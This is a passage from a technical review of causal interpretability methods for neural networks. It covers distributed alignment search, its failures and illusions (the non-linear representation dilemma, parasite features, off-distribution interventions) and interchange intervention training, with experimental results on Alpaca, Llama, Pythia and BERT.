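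When the search succeeded, each variable needed only 5% to 10% of the representation, or roughly 200 to 400 coordinates. Wu and colleagues searched seven of the 32 layers, at every token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt, and kept the best of three runs. The last column shows the score for a random rotation.

| Algorithm | Highest interchange accuracy | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
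| One boundary | 90% | about 50% |
| Both boundaries | 86% | about 50% |
| Midpoint | 70% | about 60% |
| Bracket | 72% | about 60% |

The first two algorithms clearly fit better. The first is a simplified version of the second, so they aren't rival explanations. Picking the best place and the best run inflates every score a little, but hardly enough to explain a 14-point gap.

The high scores were concentrated in a few places. At layer 10, just after the price, swapping the boundary variables had an accuracy of 83%, compared with 53% for a random rotation. Accuracy fell over the next few tokens and rose again in later layers at the last token of the prompt. Wu and colleagues concluded that Alpaca completes both comparisons around layer 10 and later copies the results to the last token, where it produces its answer.

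Because the search began at the price, the low score for the bracket is evidence only against an algorithm that carries the whole bracket forward to the price token and those after it. Alpaca must still represent the two bounds somewhere to compare the price with them, most likely at the tokens where they appear. The study also does not show how Alpaca compares two prices, because the algorithm treats each comparison as a single step.

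### Changing the prompt

A rotation with nearly 17 million adjustable numbers might fit peculiarities of the training prompts. To check this, Wu and colleagues trained it on some prompts and used it unchanged on others:

- After training with bounds of $5.49 and $8.49, they tested it with bounds of $2.51 and $5.51. Interchange accuracy was 94% on the old bounds and 95% on the new ones.
- They put irrelevant sentences written by GPT-4 in front of the prompt, such as "Kiwis fly in their dreams." Accuracy for both boundaries was 83%, compared with 86% originally.
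- They told Alpaca to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". Accuracy was again 83%, with the losses mainly in the last layers at the final token, where the model presumably turns its result into a particular word.

These results are the best evidence in the study, because a subspace that only pushed the model towards the word "yes" should have failed the third test. As another control, the researchers ran the search on the first layer of a LLaMA network with random weights. Accuracy was 69%, barely above the 66% from always giving the most common answer, and fell to zero on the changed prompts.

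Wu and colleagues also tested 1,000 prompts that Alpaca answers incorrectly, and interchange accuracy was 71%. They contrast this with the model's accuracy of zero on these prompts and take it as a sign that Alpaca uses the same mechanism when it fails. Zero is too low a baseline, though, because chance is probably nearer to half. A swap that has no effect leaves the wrong answer in place, which counts as a success whenever the algorithm predicts that the correct answer should flip.

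### A benchmark and a missing carry

Two years later, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark of interpretability methods, compared distributed alignment search with other ways of choosing what to swap. The alternatives learned which single neurons to swap, or which features of a sparse autoencoder, or simply swapped the whole representation. These are the interchange accuracies at the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B:

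| Variable | Learned rotation | Single neurons | Autoencoder features | Whole representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right option in a multiple-choice question | 91% | 73% | 65% | 68% |
| Continent of a city | 83% | 80% | 72% | 62% |
| Country of a city | 64% | 59% | 57% | 53% |
| Language of a city | 70% | 64% | 57% | 57% |
| Carry in two-digit addition | 65% | 58% | 55% | 45% |

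The learned rotation had the highest score in every row. Mueller and colleagues don't find this surprising, because it is the only method that constructs its directions to match the algorithm's predictions, while the others choose among existing directions. The scores for cities also look better than they are, because half of those tests swap one attribute, such as a city's country, and check a different one, which should not change. A swap with no effect would therefore score about 50%.

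The search failed mainly at finding the carry. In 17 + 25, the units add up to 12, so a person writes 2 and carries 1. If a network does the same, copying the carry from 30 + 47, where it is 0, into 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 32. The search found only faint signs of this in Llama. In Gemma 2 2B its best score was 35%, which Mueller and colleagues describe as chance, and even single neurons scored higher, at 43%. The researchers suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form that no rotation can isolate.

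### Fourteen months make February

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, May 2026) offers a possible reason for the missing carry. The study asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as what month is six months after August. Earlier research had found that language models represent the months as points on a circle, so Llama might be expected to find the answer by moving six steps around it.

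Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find where the model combines the month with the number of steps. At the last token of the prompt, they could swap either one with over 95% accuracy just before the feed-forward network in layer 18. Just after that network, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 points, and swapping the answer began to work instead. Weekdays, hours of the day and ordinary addition followed a similar pattern, although they ran a separate search for each task. The circle of months did not appear at that token until several layers later.

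This suggested that the model was simply adding. To test this, they copied the learned subspaces between tasks. Copying from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months should make the model answer "February", the fourteenth month if one keeps counting past December. At layer 18, these swaps produced the predicted month about as often as the unaltered model answered month questions correctly. In the other direction, copying from the August question into an addition problem made the model output 14, or sometimes 114. Over 60% of swaps from months gave the predicted number, counting answers that were 100 too high, and none gave a month. Llama often computes the right sum even when it answers wrongly. For example, it failed on "twenty months after October", but copying from that question into an addition problem produced 30.

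Most of the addition in that layer depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the feed-forward network. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in that network reduced it only to 86%. The neurons fall into groups that respond to the sum in cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. For 18 + 4, one group represents that the sum is even, and another that it leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Feucht and colleagues call the method base-10 addition because none of the cycles has the length of a week or a year.

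A network that adds in this way may not need a carry, since each group can compute its own remainder from the two inputs. This would explain why the benchmark found so little sign of one in Llama. Feucht and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and they don't explain how the later layers turn 14 into February. Their results cover only one model and questions that count forwards.

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for a carry variable in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model whose developers also released versions from earlier stages of its training. He used the Boundless search on pairs of four-digit additions in which one column receives a carry in only one of the two problems. He chose the pairs so that swapping the carry should change only one digit of the answer. On 64 new pairs, the swap produced the predicted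 answer once (1.6%) in a version taken after the first stage of fine-tuning and eight times (12.5%) in the finished model.

His criterion is stricter than the benchmark's, because a swap with no effect always fails and every digit has to be right. Still, the result is poor. By contrast, probes at the end of the prompt predicted the incoming carry with 71% accuracy in the early version and 74% in the finished one, compared with 57% from guessing the more common value. But pushing the representation along the probe's direction had no measurable effect on the answer. Dalton cautions that he may have searched in the wrong places or trained the rotation badly, or that the model may not use a carry as people do. The model may also keep the information in several places. When he blocked the finished model's access to a written step that used a carry, its answers changed about as often as when he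 blocked a random step. Blocking the step before it as well had a clearer effect.

### Several algorithms in one network

Someone has to propose the algorithm before the search can begin. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only some of the possible algorithms for the price task, and that even a perfect score would not make an algorithm the only correct description.

Work on pronouns shows how this can complicate the result. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) gave language models short stories in which a technician goes by "they" and a customer by "she", then asked for the technician's pronoun in a final sentence. They proposed three algorithms a model might use: remember which pronoun belongs to the technician ("they"), repeat the latest pronoun ("she") or follow the stereotype for the job ("he"). The Boundless search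 found a subspace for each algorithm in all six models they searched, with accuracies at the best layer from 60% to 100%.

In Alpaca, the scores had separated good hypotheses from bad ones, but here Trinley and colleagues could not rule out any candidate. They conclude that all three mechanisms are active and compete, and a weighted mixture of them predicted at least 91% of the models' choices. They may be right, but the subspaces are less distinct than one would expect from three separate scores. When they tested each learned rotation on data designed for the others, the rotations for remembering and for stereotypes tended to succeed and fail together. Both link the pronoun to the job, so they may be picking up much the same information.

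### Variables that no rotation can isolate

The search also assumes that each variable lies in a linear subspace, so it can miss a variable that later layers could easily read. Suppose two neurons each take the value 1 or −1. Let V be whether they have the same sign, and W be the sign of the first neuron. The base input gives (1, 1) and the source gives (−1, 1). Copying V from the source while keeping W from the base should give (1, −1), which requires changing the second neuron. But the two inputs differ only in the first neuron, and copying part of that difference along any direction either changes the first neuron or changes nothing. No rotation can therefore produce (1, −1).

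An obvious remedy is to allow nonlinear maps. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark, in which one team added a nonlinear step when training the rotation. In Llama, the best score rose from 64% to 79% for a city's country and from 70% to 79% for its language, but stayed at 65% for the carry. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible map can learn to compute the variable itself, so a high score would no longer show that the network computes it.

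## Untrained networks that pass the test

Arad and colleagues' warning about flexible maps applies even to untrained networks. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) replaced the rotation in distributed alignment search with a much more flexible function. Language models with random weights then appeared to follow an algorithm for a task they could not do.

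The task was a version of the one about names. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and the text continues "Kristi gave it to", the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm has a single variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and outputs the other name. Copying the variable's value from a sentence where the giver is named first should change the answer here to "Kristi".

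The researchers looked for this variable in the middle layer of four Pythia models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Pythia is a family of open language models whose developers released copies from many stages of training. The swap uses the same formula as before, but replaces the rotation with φ, a neural network that can also run backwards, and the reverse rotation with the inverse of φ, written φ⁻¹. The researchers trained φ on a million swaps, each of which copied half of the coordinates.

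Models of all four sizes reached an interchange accuracy of 100% with random weights, although only the two larger ones had learned the task by the end of training. The largest model began to answer correctly only after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer φ scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before the first step. Rotations gave more sensible results, with scores that rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and came close to 100% only at the end.

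An untrained model can pass because the output of its later layers still depends on the representation they receive. Training φ effectively searches for representations that make those random layers output "Juana" or "Kristi" when each is the correct answer, so φ, rather than the model, learns the task.

The test sentences were new to φ but used names it had already seen. When the researchers tested φ on new names, they could no longer find an alignment for the untrained model. For the trained model, the flexible map still scored 100% and the rotation did reasonably well. Testing on new names is therefore a valuable check, and so is running the same search on an untrained copy of the network. Wu and colleagues had done this second check for Alpaca, and a rotation barely beat guessing on the untrained copy.

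### Why any algorithm fits

Sutter and colleagues also prove that the problem is general. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

1. One could list all possible inputs in a sequence, even if it never ends. This is true of texts.
2. Different inputs always produce different representations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some representation that makes the remaining layers output it.
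4. The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network answers every input correctly.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm that solves the task passes every interchange test on the network, provided that φ can be any reversible function.

The network that adds three digits shows how the proof works. Copying S from (4, 5, 9) into (1, 2, 3) was supposed to separate two hypotheses, because the network should output 12 if S is x + y and 15 if S is y + z.

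To make the first hypothesis pass, we choose a φ that gives every input a serial number in each coordinate, so that any single coordinate identifies the input. Assumption 2 makes this possible. Whichever coordinate we choose for S then determines x, y and z, and therefore S. After the swap, one coordinate holds a serial number for (4, 5, 9) and the others hold those for (1, 2, 3). No real input produces this mixture, so we can choose which representation φ⁻¹ turns it into. We pick one that makes the later layers output 12, such as a point extremely close to the representation of (5, 5, 2). There are always more such points than mixtures, so we never have to use one twice, and φ stays reversible.

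To make the second hypothesis pass, we keep the same network and build another φ that sends the same mixture to a point near the representation of (5, 5, 5), so the network outputs 15. All the information about which algorithm to follow is in φ, which works like a table with the right answer to every possible swap. Every network that meets the five assumptions passes for every algorithm, so we can't learn how a network gets from its input to its answer by checking whether it passes.

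Most of the assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer (the type of network behind GPT-2 and Pythia) with random weights satisfies the second assumption with probability one. The third can fail because some language models cannot produce certain words, but this seems rare.

The fifth assumption excludes the untrained models, so the theorem does not cover the experiment's results on them. The assumption is necessary because when an input is swapped with itself, φ⁻¹ undoes φ and the network gives its usual answer. A network that cannot do the task would fail on such pairs, but a random pair hardly ever contains the same sentence twice. Researchers should therefore report a network's ordinary accuracy beside its interchange accuracy, as Sutter and colleagues do.

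The theorem guarantees only that a suitable φ exists, and finding it can be hard. In a small network for the equality task with two pairs of objects, the researchers tested an algorithm whose only variable is a copy of the first object. Accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. When they trained φ on 1.28 million swaps, its accuracy did not exceed 55% even on those swaps. When they trained it on only 1,000, it could memorise the answers and got over 99% of them right. For the more natural algorithms, which compare one or both pairs, flexible maps scored almost perfectly at every layer of the trained network. The most complex map scored over 80% in an untrained network.

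Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If researchers allow only linear maps, they may miss variables that the network stores non-linearly, but if they allow any map, the test is uninformative. Nobody has a principled rule for how much flexibility to allow in between. Researchers had the same argument about probes years earlier, because a complex probe can memorise the property it is supposed to detect, and they never settled it.

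### Two algorithms, one network

In these experiments, nobody knew for certain which algorithm the trained networks used. To remove this doubt, Sutter and colleagues trained small networks to follow a particular one. Each input consisted of three pairs of objects. If A, B and C stand for "the first pair matches", "the second pair matches" and "the third pair matches", two equivalent formulas give the right answer:

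(A and B) or (B and C)

B and (A or C)

One network learned to store "A and B" and "B and C" in its second layer, and another learned to store B and "A or C". With rotations, the scores showed which algorithm each network had learned. In the first network, the learned algorithm scored about 100% in the second layer and the rival about 75%. In the second network, the rival scored about 65%. With a flexible φ, both algorithms scored almost perfectly in both networks.

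Méloux and colleagues had already shown, also in 2025, that several algorithms can fit the same network and that one algorithm can fit several different parts of it. Having two algorithms fit is harmless when one is a simplified version of the other, as with the one-boundary and two-boundary algorithms for Alpaca. Neither of the two formulas here is a simplified version of the other. When B is false, "A and B" and "B and C" are both false whatever A and C are, so a network that stores only those two results cannot recover "A or C".

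A high score for one algorithm is therefore weak evidence until competing algorithms have been tested the same way. The comparison is useful only if the map is restricted enough that some algorithms fail, so the 25-point gap in the first network is informative but the perfect scores are not.

### What may count as a representation

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem and connect it to an older philosophical debate. Hilary Putnam and John Searle had objected that if an object performs a computation whenever its states can be mapped onto the computation's steps, then almost anything performs almost any computation. David Chalmers replied that the object's parts must also have the right causal relations to one another. The theorem shows that this requirement is still too weak if the mapping can be arbitrary.

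A circuit for the equality task illustrates the problem. The natural algorithm compares each pair and then compares the two results. The circuit instead has a unit D₁ that compares the first pair and a unit D₂ that computes the final answer from all four objects in one step. The output copies D₂, nothing else uses D₁, and no part of the circuit compares the second pair by itself.

However, D₁ and D₂ agree exactly when the second pair matches, so we can define a new variable as "D₁ and D₂ agree" and treat it as the missing comparison. Suppose both pairs match, so D₁ and D₂ are both 1. If we set D₁ to 0 and hold the new variable fixed, D₂ must also become 0, and the output changes to "no". The natural algorithm predicts the same output when the first pair differs and the second matches. The circuit passes the test, although D₁ never affects its output in normal use.

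Geiger and colleagues accept that even this circuit implements the natural algorithm in a minimal sense, because anyone who knows the translation can control the output as the algorithm predicts. But they think some true claims of this kind explain little. We usually want an explanation to help us predict what a system will do with inputs we haven't tried, or after more training. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair, we expect her to solve it with arrows too. A contrived translation gives us no reason to expect a system to generalize like this, because nothing in the system makes new inputs fit the translation.

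They take a similar view of representation. They start from an account on which an internal state represents that two faces match if it carries this information, the system uses the information, and the state can be wrong. Whether a state meets these conditions depends largely on its causal role. Since arbitrary translations make it possible to find a state with almost any causal role, they conclude that the role alone is not enough when the aim is to predict new behaviour. How the system learns and handles new inputs also matters.

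Linear maps may have an advantage because the next layer of a network can read a weighted sum directly, so a variable found with a linear map is at least in a form the network could easily use. Geiger and colleagues cite a study in which variables found with linear maps helped predict a model's answers to altered questions, such as when the price in the price task was in Turkish lira. In 2025, they knew of no variable in a large pretrained language model that required a nonlinear map. But small networks trained to repeat a sequence store symbols nonlinearly, using the direction of a list of numbers for the symbol and its size for the position. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to differ between kinds of systems.

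The test with new names supports their emphasis on generalisation, because it separated the trained model from the untrained one when the ordinary test could not. But new inputs are not always enough. In the small networks, every test input was a fresh set of random numbers, and flexible maps still passed for both formulas. The new inputs have to differ from the training inputs in a way the map could not have learned, such as an unfamiliar name or a different answer format. Geiger and colleagues also suggest that the maps in the proof are hard to learn even with reversible neural networks. This was true of the algorithm that copies the first object, but the researchers found maps for several other algorithms without much trouble.

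I think the reply gives a good reason to restrict the map but does not establish how far to restrict it. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps, because scores with these maps follow the model's accuracy more closely, but they admit they cannot justify this preference formally.

### Gender and verbs

Linear maps also have problems, which resemble the trick with the circuit. One direction in the representation carries the information, another affects the output, and the map joins them. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a made-up rule that English verbs agree with the gender of their subject, which gives "the man is" but "the woman are". A competent language model does not follow this rule, so a search for it should fail.

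Take an illustrative representation of two numbers. The first, h₁, is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and the later layers ignore it. The second, h₂, controls the verb, which is plural if h₂ is above zero. Both sentences have a singular subject, so h₂ is −0.5 in both:

man: (−1, −0.5)

woman: (1, −0.5)

Now suppose we use a rotation of 45 degrees and copy only the component along the diagonal from the woman's sentence into the man's. The two representations differ by (2, 0), and the part of this difference along the diagonal is (1, 1). The man's representation becomes (0, 0.5), so the model writes "are". Copying from the man's sentence into the woman's changes her representation to (0, −1.5), so the model writes "is". Gender appears to control the verb, although the model never uses h₁.

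Makelov and colleagues had described a similar effect in 2023 and called it an interpretability illusion. In their version, h₂ is dormant, meaning that it has the same value for every real input and moves only when someone intervenes. They considered such results unfaithful to the model because h₁ lies in a direction that later layers ignore. Wu and colleagues replied that this is not a fault in itself, since a genuine variable may lie partly in such a direction. (Geiger is an author of both papers.)

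A small change to the example shows why the reply is reasonable. Suppose that h₁ and h₂ are both −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one, and that later layers still use only h₂. Copying along the diagonal turns (−1, −1) into (1, 1). Half of this change is to h₁, which later layers don't use, but the result is correct, and the diagonal does carry the subject's grammatical number. One way to tell this case from the illusion is to copy h₂ alone, which still works here but would do nothing in the gender example, where h₂ is the same in both sentences.

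Sutter and colleagues call any such link between two unrelated directions a "parasite feature". The model need not always ignore the first direction, and the second need not be dormant. In real text, h₂ changes whenever the subject becomes plural. Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can create the link if the two groups of inputs are far enough apart compared with the spread within each. They prove the same for rotations under stricter conditions, so restricting the search to rotations makes parasite features less likely but doesn't rule them out.

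They then found the false agreement rule in the billion-parameter model Pythia 1B. Rotating the representation had some effect on the verb, but a slightly more flexible map, which also applies a linear transformation to two of the rotated coordinates, had a much stronger effect. Searching for a rule that nobody believes in is a useful control, because a method that finds it as easily as the rule under study is too flexible.

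The false rule also fails on some swaps in the example with two numbers. Copying from one woman's sentence into another's changes nothing, and the model still writes "is" where the rule predicts "are". Including such swaps in the score would reveal that the model doesn't follow the rule, but this check doesn't work for tasks the model already does correctly.

### The carry again

One such task is addition. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, but rotations had revealed hardly any sign of a variable for the carry. The more flexible map from the gender experiment did clearly better, and by the usual standard this would have counted as finding that variable.

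To see what the map had found, Sutter and colleagues moved representations to different points in the plane of its two special coordinates and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry formed separate clusters along one diagonal. Moving a representation along the perpendicular diagonal could raise or lower the answer by ten, but the unaltered sums all lay in between, where the answer stayed the same. Position along the first diagonal therefore showed whether a sum had a carry, but it had no effect on the answer until the map converted it into movement along the second. For the real agreement between subject and verb, by contrast, singular and plural sentences each lay in the region that produces their own verb form.

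Deleting the whole plane only reduced addition accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random planes left it at 99.1% on average. The same kind of map could also use the carry to change answers by amounts other than ten, which no sensible method of addition would do.

Together these results are strong evidence that the model doesn't use this feature to add. The deletion alone would be weaker evidence, since other parts of a network can compensate for damage, as McGrath and colleagues and Rushing and Nanda found. Llama could still store a carry in some nonlinear form, but the result fits what Feucht and colleagues found about how the model adds.

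Both checks are easy enough to become routine. After finding a variable with a flexible linear map, a researcher can delete the variable and see whether the model still does the task. The researcher can also plot where unaltered inputs lie in relation to the outputs they should produce.

### Activations that never occur

All the swaps described so far assume that the network can handle the altered representation. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that this representation often lies outside the range that real inputs produce.

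Altering a network's representations sometimes unavoidably takes them outside the region that natural ones fill. Suppose that this region is a circle of radius 1 centred at (0, 0). Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates between every pair of natural representations will produce at least one outside the region, unless the region is a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. They also measured the effect in real models with three common methods: shifting a representation by the difference between two averages, rebuilding it with a sparse autoencoder, and the Boundless search that Wu and colleagues had used on Alpaca. With each method, the altered representations differed more from natural ones than two samples of natural ones differed from each other.

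A tiny network shows how this can mislead. It receives four numbers and has three units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

If the units add up to more than zero, the network assigns the input to class A, and otherwise to class B. There are two natural inputs in each class. To turn a B into an A, we add the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5):

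| Input | h | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| First B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Second B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B, shifted | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B, shifted | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The shift works both times, but the first B becomes an A only because of u₃, which is zero for every natural input. The result therefore doesn't confirm that the shift captures what makes an input an A. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. They point out that if we first move the shifted representation to the nearest mixture of natural A's, the network no longer labels it A. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because the nearest mixture is the average of the two A's, and the network labels that average B even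 when no B has been shifted. The activity of u₃ is better evidence, because it shows directly that the altered run used a route that natural inputs don't use.

An unnatural representation can also have effects that the test doesn't reveal. In a larger version of this network, a signal from the context can trigger a third class, C. The signal normally has to be at least 1, but after the shift anything above 0.75 is enough. In contexts where it is 0.75 or lower, the intervention looks safe. Testing in varied contexts would make us less likely to miss such effects, though nobody can test every context.

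Other departures are harmless. If later layers use only the sign of a number, changing it from 2 to 5 doesn't affect the output, even if 5 never occurs. Changes in directions that later layers ignore don't affect it either, which is close to Wu and colleagues' point about the illusion. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim being made. A change that cancels out before the output doesn't matter for a claim only about what a layer contributes to the answer, but it may matter for a claim about the steps in between.

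As a remedy, they add a penalty to the training of the alignment. Suppose a swap should produce a representation in which the price is above the lower bound and below the upper one. They average the natural representations of prompts for which both are true, and penalise the altered representation for its distance from that average:

total error = ε × distance penalty + error in the output

On Wu and colleagues' price task, a small penalty weight ε brought the altered representations closer to natural ones without reducing interchange accuracy. In artificial data with ten classes, training on a version of the penalty alone reduced the discrepancy from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy rose from 99.7% to 99.9%. The resulting alignments also worked better on classes outside the range used in training. Across those experiments, the discrepancy explained 73% of the variation in how well alignments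 transferred.

The penalty might also discourage parasites. In the gender example, h₂ averages −0.5 for sentences about a woman, so a swap that raises it to 0.5 would incur a larger penalty. But the penalty applies to harmless departures as well as harmful ones, and Grant and colleagues caution that a hidden pathway can still be active when the distance is smaller. They recommend that researchers report how far their interventions move representations outside the natural range, excluding changes that don't affect later layers. High interchange accuracy doesn't show this, since both shifts in the tiny network produced the right class.

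## Training a network to follow a causal model

A flexible enough search can find almost any algorithm in a network, because it adjusts the alignment until the swaps succeed. Interchange intervention training fixes the alignment beforehand and adjusts the network instead. The researcher writes a high-level model, chooses which neurons should hold each of its variables, and trains the network until swapping those neurons' values has the effects the model predicts. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*.

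### One training step

Their introductory example is another two-neuron network that computes "p and q":

h₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q

h₂ = 0.05p + 0.5q

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1

The answer is "true" if the output is above zero, and the network is right on all four inputs. The high-level model has one variable for p and another for q. The researchers want h₁ to hold p and h₂ to hold q, which isn't quite the case yet. One training step works like this:

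1. Choose a base input and a source input, here p = 0, q = 1 and p = 1, q = 0.
2. Run the network on both, and copy h₁ from the source run into the base run. Now h₁ is 0.45 and h₂ is 0.5, so the output is −0.05, or "false".
3. Make the same swap in the high-level model. Both its variables are now 1, so the answer should be "true".
4. Adjust the weights to move the network's output towards "true".

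The step changes the network to

h₁ = 0.501p + 0.05q

h₂ = 0.05p + 0.551q

output = 1.023h₁ + 1.026h₂ − 0.949

The same swap now gives 0.13, or "true". There are 32 possible swaps, 16 ordered pairs of inputs for each of the two variables. The original network matched the high-level model on 26 of them (81.25%), and the new one matches it on all 32. In a larger network, training adjusts the weights below the swapped neurons twice, once through the base run and once through the source run.

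In general, training minimises

Σ error[C(a, with V taken from a′), N(a, with L taken from a′)]

where C is the high-level model, N the network, V a variable and L the neurons that should hold it. The sum runs over pairs of inputs a and a′. Researchers normally add the usual error on the task itself.

If this sum is zero over all pairs, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network. No term can be negative, so every term must then be zero, which happens only if the two outputs agree. The converse doesn't hold. After the step above, every swap gives the right answer, but the error is still positive because an output of 0.13 is only weakly "true".

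In practice, training uses only a sample of pairs and stops before the error reaches zero, so researchers still have to measure interchange accuracy on new inputs. The guarantee also covers only one variable at a time. For a model with several variables, Geiger and colleagues add a separate sum for each.

### Digits that point to other digits

They first tested the method on images made of four handwritten digits in a square. The top-left digit determines which of the other three is the correct answer. If it is 0 to 3, the answer is the top-right digit; if it is 4 to 6, the bottom-left; and if it is 7 to 9, the bottom-right. The high-level model has a variable for each digit and a rule that picks one of them. The researchers divided an early layer of ResNet18, a standard image network, into quadrants and assigned one digit to each quadrant.

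They left some digits out of each position in the training images. For example, the top-right digit was never 1, 2 or 3. The test images contained the missing cases. Every version of the network got over 99% of the training images right, but the test results varied enormously:

| Training | Test accuracy | Interchange accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| With probes for the four digits | 0.0% | 20.5% |
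| With extra images made by swapping digits | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange intervention training | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Interchange intervention training with probes | 96.0% | 96.6% |
| Interchange intervention training, same-position swaps only | 0.1% | 16.9% |

The probes predict each digit from its quadrant, and training adjusts the network to make these predictions more accurate. This training alone did not improve the test score. The network could already recognise the digits, and making them easier to predict from their quadrants did not teach it to handle a 2 at the top right.

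The last row shows that most of the improvement comes from training the network to give a digit the same meaning in every position, which can be done without swapping internal states. No training image has a 2 in the top right, so copying one top-right quadrant into another can never put a 2 there, but copying from the bottom right can. The extra images achieve nearly the same thing by moving the pictures themselves, with the high-level model supplying the new labels. Swapping internal states added another three points.

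### Instructions in a grid world

In the second experiment, a network takes a grid of objects and a command that refers to one of them, such as a small yellow square, and outputs a sequence of moves. The high-level model extracts the size, colour and shape from the command, locates the object, calculates the horizontal and vertical distances to it, and produces the moves. Geiger and colleagues assigned size, colour and shape to 25 numbers each in the representation of the noun, and each distance to one half of the state from which the network starts producing moves.

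Each of the four tests included something that was not in the training data: yellow squares, small cylinders, targets to the south-west, or sequences of more than ten moves. The table shows how often the whole sequence was right, with interchange accuracy in brackets.

| Training | New colour | New size | New direction | New length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56% (44%) | 42% (36%) | 0% (0%) | 6% (0%) |
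| With probes | 77% (68%) | 39% (46%) | 0% (0%) | 9% (0%) |
| Interchange intervention training | 74% (71%) | 66% (65%) | 0% (5%) | 10% (5%) |
| Both | 80% (71%) | 75% (75%) | 15% (12%) | 26% (8%) |

Combining the methods worked best on every test, but the network did not generalize as well as the high-level model, which solves all four tests perfectly. A target to the south-west requires three left turns, and even the best network usually failed to produce the right sequence.

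### Quantified sentences

The third experiment again used BERT and the pairs of sentences such as "every baker eats no bread". Earlier swaps had suggested that BERT partly represents how phrases in the two sentences are related. Geiger and colleagues predicted that BERT would solve the task if training made it represent one such relation fully. They chose the relation between the verb phrases, such as "happily eats some stale bread" and "eat some bread", and assigned it to BERT's representation of the first sentence's verb. They trained BERT on a million pairs of examples and tried to make about half of the swaps change the correct label.

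When Geiger and colleagues placed the variable in layer 6 or later, both task accuracy and interchange accuracy came close to 100%. Placing it in earlier layers gave worse results. Training on extra sentences, made by exchanging whole verb phrases, also gave perfect task accuracy, but interchange accuracy stayed very low. They conclude that interchange intervention training is necessary for a network that is both accurate and interpretable. This conclusion is too strong, because they checked the network trained on extra sentences only at the locations they had chosen. That network may well store the relation somewhere else, where a search for the best location could have found it.

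The choice of neurons matters for training too. In the digit task, assigning the variables to layers near the output was ineffective, and so was dividing the early layer in a way that didn't match the four pictures. In the grid world, results varied substantially with the assignment. Users have to know something about how information flows through the network, or try several assignments.

### Matching a larger model

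The high-level model can be another neural network instead of one written by a person. In distillation, engineers train a small "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher". *Causal Distillation for Language Models* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2021) also requires the student to respond to swaps as the teacher does.

In their illustration, both models fill the gap in "I ate some ___" with part of their representations copied from "The water ___ solid". The teacher now predicts "pizza" and the student "salad", so training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. At each step, the researchers pick one of the student's layers at random and swap the representations of 30% of the tokens, both in that layer and in the teacher's matching layers.

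The teacher was BERT, with 12 layers, and the main student had six. The table compares ordinary distillation with the version that had the lowest perplexity, averaged over 15 runs. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts hidden words, so lower is better.

| Measure | Ordinary distillation | With swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 15.69 | 13.45 |
| Average score on GLUE (language understanding) | 75.80 | 77.14 |
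| Exact answers on SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 70.23 | 71.94 |
| F1 score for recognising names | 92.12 | 92.35 |

These gains are modest but consistent. Wu and colleagues also point out that their student reached 97% of the GLUE score of DistilBERT, a well-known distilled model, with 97% less training text. Most of that result doesn't come from the swaps, since ordinary distillation on the same small dataset already reached 95%. The swaps require extra runs of both models, so the student trained with them used more computation than the other student on the same data. All these measures concern performance, so they don't show how closely the student's intermediate steps match the teacher's.

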